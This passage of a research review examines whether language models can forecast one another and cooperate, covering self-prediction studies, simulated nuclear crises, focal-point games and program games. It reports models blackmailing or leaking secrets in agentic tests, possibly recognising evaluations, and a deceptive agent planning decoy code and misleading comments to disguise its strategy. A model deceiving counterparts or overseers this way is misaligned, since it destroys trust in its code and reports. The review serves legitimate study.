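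Testing the target model in rehearsals also predicted its behaviour surprisingly badly. Another model wrote practice scenarios from a description of the real ones, and the researchers used the target's behaviour in them as the forecast. The correlation with its actual behaviour was 0.14, and 0.11 when the writing model had also seen the real test items. The exception was a set of scenarios in which a model can resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. For these, rehearsals written from a description alone reached 0.56, better than any other method, but rehearsals written after seeing the real items reached only 0.27. The latter copied the format of the originals, an inbox full of emails, but mostly failed to recreate the pressure that had led models to misbehave. A company that rehearses a negotiation with a rival's public model could easily make the same mistake.

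### Shared behaviour and model-specific behaviour

How easy a model is to forecast depends on how much its behaviour differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this for each evaluation. Let r be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c the highest correlation that a perfect forecast could reach, given the noise in the measurements. The model-specific share is

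1 − (r/c)².

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56, so a little over half of the measurable variation is specific to that model. The table compares this share with the accuracy of two forecasts.

| Behaviour | Model-specific share | Forecast from other models' behaviour | Model's own forecast, with the test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answering exam questions correctly** | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
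| **Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points** | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| **Using a forbidden tool under pressure** | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| **Handing a customer over to a human** | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| **Treating demographic groups differently** | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| **Breaking an airline's rules for a customer** | 0.97 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

Models score poorly on the same exam subjects, so anyone who has tested a few of them can predict where another will score poorly. A rival needs access to the model only to predict the behaviours near the bottom of the table, where other models are a poor guide.

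Of the nine evaluations, the airline one comes closest to testing whether an agent will keep an agreement. The model works as a booking agent under a policy of about 1,300 words. A simulated customer repeatedly demands a change the policy forbids, and the software lets the model make it. None of the methods in the study predicted the model's behavior well. The best method, averaging other models' answers about themselves, scored 0.24.

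These figures are rough. The airline evaluation has only seven test conditions, and a model forecasting its own behaviour received only the opening of each conversation. The model-specific share also depends on which models are compared, and some of it may be variation that no one could reveal by questioning a model. The top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable because they held in both halves of the data.

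Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their predictions from a description were 0.02 better (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). When the models could see the test items, frontier models averaged 0.36 and smaller models 0.32. Where the frontier models did improve, they seemed to have become better at predicting AI assistants in general, since their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

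The interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement. The comparison also leaves out the agentic evaluations, because some frontier models misbehaved so rarely in them that there was almost nothing to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether those models were well behaved or had recognised that they were being tested. The study tried only low-effort reasoning, and its three frontier models are all older than the GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models that Erdogan and colleagues used in their bargaining experiments.

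### Does a model know itself better than a rival can?

Earlier work had suggested that models do have private knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character it would write. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's actual behavior. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model still predicted itself better than the second did. The advantage held for simple tasks, but the method failed on more complex ones.

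If this held generally, it would make cooperation through prediction harder, because a rival that had studied a model's entire record would still predict it less accurately than it predicts itself. A simpler explanation is that the two models being compared differ in training and habits, so a model may predict itself best merely because the other model is less like it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested that explanation on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured each model's real preferences from the probabilities it assigned to two sentences or two possible next words. They also asked each model which sentence was grammatical or which word fitted better, then checked how closely one model's answers matched another model's real preferences.

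Models described each other more accurately the more similar they were. Once Song and colleagues allowed for similarity, a model was no better at describing itself than at describing another model. Two models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training described each other about as well as they described themselves. This suggests that near-copies have an advantage in predicting each other, and that a model from another developer would need some other way to predict as well. However, the study tested grammar, which is very different from negotiation, and its models had no special training in self-prediction.

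Later results mostly point the same way. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Llama and Qwen models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour over each other's. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whose behaviour it was explaining. Models may still have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could, about 20% of the time, detect a concept artificially inserted into their calculations. But it is much harder to imagine a model knowing how often it would break a promise than detecting a single thought.

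Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

Another problem is that a model's forecast of a named rival may track its own behaviour more closely than the rival's. Blandfort and Pawar showed six models the exact test items and asked each how another named model would do. On exam questions, the forecasts correlated at 0.21 with the behaviour of the model being predicted and at 0.28 with that of the model making the prediction. Reading a question seems to trigger the forecaster's own way of answering it, which then influences its forecasts of other models. These results came from a preliminary part of the data,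 and a related self-prediction advantage found there did not reappear in the final test, so the effect may not be stable.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In all of these experiments, the model being forecast isn't responding to the forecaster. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models forecast each other during play. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

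Each turn went as follows.

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could believe the opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action, gave its confidence as high, medium or low, and explained its reasoning.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal.

Both sides acted at the same time, so each had to make its forecast before seeing the other's move. They chose from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the steps, but Payne scored each step, with surrender at −95, a return to the starting position at 0 and full nuclear war at 1,000.

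| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The models' results in the table aren't strictly comparable, because each model mostly forecast the other two and so faced different opponents. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated aggression by 43 points and Gemini overestimated it by 55. A margin of 50 points can also include very different outcomes, since a final nuclear warning scores 950 and full nuclear war scores 1,000.

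The worst prediction errors came in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against the other models. With one, its average action rose from 78 points to 200 and it won six games out of eight. In one of these, it had spent 18 turns threatening more than it carried out. Gemini noted this pattern and forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign. A random accident built into the game then turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Nobody could have forecast the accident, but the campaign GPT-5.2 chose was already far more aggressive than Gemini had forecast.

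Claude made a similar mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It was well ahead and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

The forecasters had described their opponent accurately up to that point. But its record came from situations in which it could safely wait, and it behaved differently when waiting meant certain defeat. A partner deciding whether to cooperate in one large deal has the same difficulty, since the other side's record may consist entirely of deals too small to be worth cheating on.

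Payne also describes cases in which a model assumed that its opponent thought the same way it did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor judgement or poor control. Payne interprets Claude's behaviour as a deliberate strategy, a possibility that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, failed to consider.

### Opponents with a known depth of reasoning

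Nobody knows exactly how a language model chooses, so it is hard to say how good a forecast of its choices could have been. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* by using algorithms as opponents. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend. A level-0 player doesn't model its opponent, a level-1 player predicts from the opponent's past choices, and a level-2 player takes into account that the opponent is predicting it.

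In the first game, the model plays an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a level-2 algorithm plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, 67 people averaged 0.545 points a round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time and averaged 0.371, but it reached 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice and then played the best reply to that prediction for it.

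Sohail and colleagues compared these predictions with the 50% that guessing would achieve. GPT-4.1 did significantly better than chance, DeepSeek did no better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did significantly worse. The prompt still raised all three models' scores, and Gemini's rose by more than half. Players that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the benefit may have come from breaking a rigid habit. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to predict its opponent.

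The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the letters J, Q and Z replacing the usual names so that the models couldn't rely on familiar habits. GPT-5 did better than the human average when playing against algorithms at all three levels. Its results also improved as the opponent's reasoning got deeper, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model of belief to the choices, and GPT-5's choices implied a more accurate estimate of the opponent's level than people's did, especially against the level-2 algorithm.

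This is the best evidence here that a capable model can adapt to a sophisticated opponent. But the opponent followed one fixed rule for 40 rounds, and GPT-5 could see the results. Another GPT-5 would change its strategy at the same time, and a single deal would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

Models may also understand an opponent but fail to act on that understanding, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In the work it reviews, models coordinated better when they had to predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

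### Matching choices without talking

Sometimes two agents only need to make the same choice. When two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match, many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 models could find focal points.

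The study used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people, half from Amsterdam and half from Nottingham, with about 50 participants. One set of instructions was simply to pick an answer, another was to guess what a random partner would pick, and a third was to try to match the partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

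The researchers measured the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. Suppose ten players have four options, and six choose the first, two the second and two the third. Of the 45 pairs, 17 match, or about 38%. Multiplying that share by the number of options gives about 1.5, compared with about 1 if players choose at random.

When they were just told to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The difference was smaller when they had to guess or match a partner's choice. On the matching task, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the natural answer often depended on culture. Much of the models' agreement therefore comes from similar habits, which produce matching answers even when no model is trying to match. Models from the same family agreed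 more than mixed groups did.

More reasoning didn't help. When set to reason more, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, even though the order was random. Telling models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to people worked much better, and brought mixed groups of models up to or above the human level on both sets of questions.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest. Two players separately decide who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Playing against recorded human choices, the smaller GPT-oss-20B averaged 28.5 points, while its human partners averaged 18.8. GPT-oss-120B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged 32.0. The larger model caused fewer disputes without lowering its own score, and it performed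 about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player.

A focal point works because neither player wants to depart from it once each expects the other to choose it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who correctly expects cooperation still gains a point by defecting, so skill at matching another player's choice doesn't carry over to that game.

### From correlations to hit rates

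With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner predicts correctly at least two times in three and acts on the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations don't show whether models reach that accuracy. Suppose an agent defects in 10%, 20% and 30% of three equally common kinds of deal. A forecaster that gives the chances of defection as 70%, 80% and 90% has a correlation of 1 with the actual rates, but it predicts defection in every deal and is wrong in 80% of them. A forecaster that says 0% for all three kinds is right in 80% of deals, even though its forecasts don't correlate with the actual rates.

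A hit rate can be converted into a correlation in one special case. If a forecaster predicts individual choices, and both the choices and the predictions are split evenly between cooperation and defection, a hit rate of p gives a correlation of 2p − 1, so a hit rate of two thirds gives a correlation of one third. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.35 in Blandfort and Pawar's results, because their correlations compare average rates across conditions, not individual choices.

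In Payne's study, between 51% and 66% of forecasts were within 50 points, which is the closest figure to a hit rate in live play between models. It isn't directly comparable either, since the models chose among 30 actions instead of two.

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would have frontier models predict each other's choices in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and measure their accuracy. Studies of the choices themselves suggest that high accuracy might be easy to achieve without helping models cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time in the ordinary one-shot game. A forecaster that always predicted defection would almost always be right about those eight, but its accuracy would not lead them to cooperate.

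When the researchers told the same models how similar their opponent was to them, the models switched to cooperating at a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. If the models treated this score as the chance that the opponent would choose as they did, they switched at roughly the accuracy threshold. But two real agents would have to work out for themselves how similar they are.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives a very different picture of how often models cooperate. Across 25 models, cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied 48-fold. Four frontier Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot experiments. The two studies may disagree because they used different models or worded the game differently,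 and either would give a forecaster reason to be cautious about relying on published rates.

Because of these differences, identifying the opponent makes its behavior easier to predict. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a model that cooperates 70% of the time or one that cooperates 4% of the time. A forecaster that can't tell them apart does best by always predicting defection, and is right 63% of the time. If it can, it does best by predicting cooperation from the first and defection from the second, and is right 83% of the time.

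That is well above two thirds, but it gives neither model a reason to cooperate, because a forecast based on a model's name and average record stays the same whichever choice the model is about to make.

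## Do current models cooperate when they can read each other's code?

Language models can write programs that play on their behalf, so researchers can now run program games as well as prove theorems about them. To cooperate in such a game, a model has to understand the other side's program, choose to cooperate, and write a program that the other side can rely on. A model can do one of these without the others, and most experiments test only one or two.

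### Understanding a short program

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a test of code understanding called SPARC. Its 239 Python programs, taken from a public library, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and are 23 to 278 lines long. A model reads each program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the program gives the correct answer.

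A program's name can reveal its strategy, so they also tested a version without comments or strategy names, and another in which random strings replaced all the names in the code.

| Model | Original code | No strategy names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
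| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they must have been following the logic of the code. Their training data may still have helped, since it probably includes discussions of these well-known strategies.

The models did worse on the 85 programs that act partly at random. Some of those errors may be unavoidable. A program that defects with probability 5% in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so even a perfect reader would sometimes give the wrong answer.

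SPARC is also easier than reading a partner's code in a program game. The opponent in the question always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program whose choice depends on the model's own.

The best model on the test, o4-mini, dates from April 2025, and nobody seems to have published SPARC scores for 2026 models. The closest newer evidence is *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), in which strategies are short documents in plain English. One player reads the other's document and then either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to one another and to themselves, which gave 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Opus in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did in 78. The disagreements were over fine distinctions, such as whether a strategy is too generous to players who take all the money.

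One of the nine strategies shares only with players who would share with it. When it meets a copy of itself, the text allows both copies to share or both to take, as with two Copycats. All three models decided that the copies share, which Glass attributes to the models rather than to the strategy. A language model can therefore end the regress by choosing the friendlier interpretation, but this is safe only if the model reading for the other side does the same.

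Models can sometimes reconstruct a program they aren't allowed to read. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve models watched hidden programs play games, designed opponents to test them and then wrote imitations. The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34%. An imitation that matches the original most of the time could still miss a defection that the original makes only in one rare situation.

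Models don't always benefit from seeing an opponent's code. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), three models could read their opponent's previous program in Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the code in 99.3% of rounds, but its win rate was 1.8 percentage points lower than in tournaments where the code was hidden. GPT-5 opened it in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points.

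### Programs written to win, to cooperate or to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies saw the other's program from the previous stage, wrote a plan in English and turned that plan into Python. The two programs then played a game, and each received the other's current code as input.

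The two games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Each agent had one of three instructions. Some had to maximise their score, others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and the rest could mislead their opponents if it helped. All three types scored best against cooperative agents. The score-maximising and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

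GPT-4o then classified each program by comparing it with the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only type to use feints, programs meant mainly to mislead, with any frequency. Agents that only maximised their score mixed attack and defence.

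The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In that stage, an agent has no earlier program to study, so it can respond to its opponent only by writing a program that inspects the opponent's code during play. Later, the agent can study the opponent's previous program and build its response into the new one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents also found that simple variants of tit for tat, which react only to past moves, worked well and were hard to exploit.

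With ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, which it couldn't do in a single round. This limits what the results show about whether reading code leads to cooperation.

To see which instruction would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which types of agent with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. They describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, so some other program might beat the survivors.

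### How learning can undo cooperation

The Kimi K2 agents revised their programs between stages. Earlier research on much simpler learners shows how such revisions can destroy cooperation even when both sides see each other perfectly.

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Adrian Hutter (2020) studied pairs of agents that could predict each other's action before choosing their own. Four probabilities describe each agent: how often it looks at the prediction, how often it cooperates without looking, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. Each agent must act without looking at least one time in a thousand, so that the two don't go on predicting each other's predictions forever. One possible agent is ε-grounded FairBot, which usually copies its opponent's predicted action but occasionally cooperates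 without looking.

After each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents adjust their probabilities slightly in whatever direction would have raised their own score. Simple learners like these end up defecting, even if they start out close to FairBot.

1. Near-FairBots occasionally defect by chance. An agent that predicts such a defection copies it, and the other agent may then copy that.
2. An agent can avoid these chains of retaliation by cooperating without looking, which scores slightly better. Both agents therefore look less often.
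3. An agent that looks less often also responds less to what its opponent does. The opponent now gains less from rewarding cooperation, so it cooperates less, and cooperation decays over several hundred rounds.

In this work, only the simple learners failed to converge on cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as showing that transparent learning agents in general don't. Hutter also tested learners that account for how changing their own behaviour will affect the opponent's next adjustment. They resist the drift towards unconditional cooperation because it would teach the opponent to defect. With suitable settings, these learners cooperated almost all the time and averaged about 29 points, where full mutual cooperation is worth 30.

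The more sophisticated learners did much worse in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A learner could often force its opponent to give way by committing to drive straight. In one pairing, the winner averaged 39 points and the loser 1. When both used a rougher version of the calculation and looked far ahead, each expected the other to swerve, and they usually crashed. Transparency helped these learners when both preferred the same outcome, but could lead to worse results when each wanted the other to give way.

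### What models do with one fact about the opponent

We can test a model's willingness to cooperate separately from its skill with code by giving it no code, only one fact about its opponent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses a similarity score. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but always defected at 100%.

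The models that cooperated mostly explained their cooperation as the best choice for themselves and rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare. Their reasoning therefore resembles evidential decision theory more than altruism, and it makes sense only if the score is evidence about the opponent's choice.

Some models don't check whether the score is meaningful. When the researchers said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that such a score was meaningless, but sometimes cooperated anyway when it was 100%. Someone could exploit a model that cooperates on this basis by giving it a convincing number.

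The outcome can also depend on how the similarity score is calculated. When the researchers based it on how often two models gave the same answer to difficult exam questions, the scores were low and the models achieved only about 2% of the possible gains from cooperation. When the models judged their own similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same exam, they gave much higher scores and achieved 62%.

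The best similarity scores produced about as much cooperation as binding contracts did in *CoopEval* (2026), which compares several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Unlike a contract, though, a similarity score doesn't change what a player gains by defecting, so it works only as long as the models treat it as accurate.

Telling a model that it is playing against itself has even less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a 20-round game in which each player receives ten points per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. With two players, each point in the pot gives each player 0.8 points, so a player who contributes a point loses 0.2 and the other gains 0.8. They told four models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

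In the first experiment, when both were instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each contributed about three points more per round if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to pursue the common good, they contributed less if told this. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who the opponent was and stopped asking for their reasoning. With selfish instructions, the increase shrank to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.

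A third experiment used groups of four real copies. Claude Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing itself, the opposite of what it had done before. Many of the other differences weren't statistically significant. These are older models, but the results are a reason not to assume that copies of a model will cooperate once they recognise each other.

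### Writing a program that others can trust

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether another model, DeepSeek-V3, could write programs that recognise each other as cooperators. Without agreeing on a design beforehand, two copies each wrote a program that cooperates with similar programs. In ten 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

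CliqueBot would have defected throughout unless the two texts were identical, so this is an improvement. But the instructions told the model to cooperate conditionally and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would have chosen without them. Much of the cooperation may also have been a response to past moves rather than to the other program's code. The suggested ways of reading code were crude. One was to count how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear, and a defector could pass that test by filling an unused part of its program with the word "COOPERATE".

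The programs had to rely on such methods because they could search the opponent's code for patterns during play, but the language model that might have understood it worked only between stages. Glass points out that a program could send the opponent's code to an AI agent, which could recognise a cooperator whose code looks unfamiliar but might also misread one. In his game, a player who loses a share because somebody misreads its strategy loses about five times as much as it would by sharing once and getting nothing back.

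A deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows why this analysis can be difficult. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making its program look as if it simply went for the nearest coin. To do this, it planned to include a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The submitted program contains neither, so it was much less deceptive than planned.

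That program predicts its opponent's reply from a built-in copy of the method the opponent used at the previous stage. It never reads the opponent's current code, so its predictions could fail if the opponent has since changed its approach.

### Short programs and neural agents

Researchers have the models write code in these experiments partly because neural networks are hard to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and that the weights have no clear meaning because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. They therefore represent each agent's strategy as source code. A language model interprets the opponent's code and improves its own agent's program in response.

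Models succeeded on programs averaging 76 lines, which is encouraging for AI systems that would negotiate through short, readable programs. These experiments don't show that one model can read another's billions of weights, because none of them tested that.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, a submitted program also binds the agent for only one stage, after which the model can write a completely different one. An opponent that fully understood the current program would still have to predict what the model will write next.
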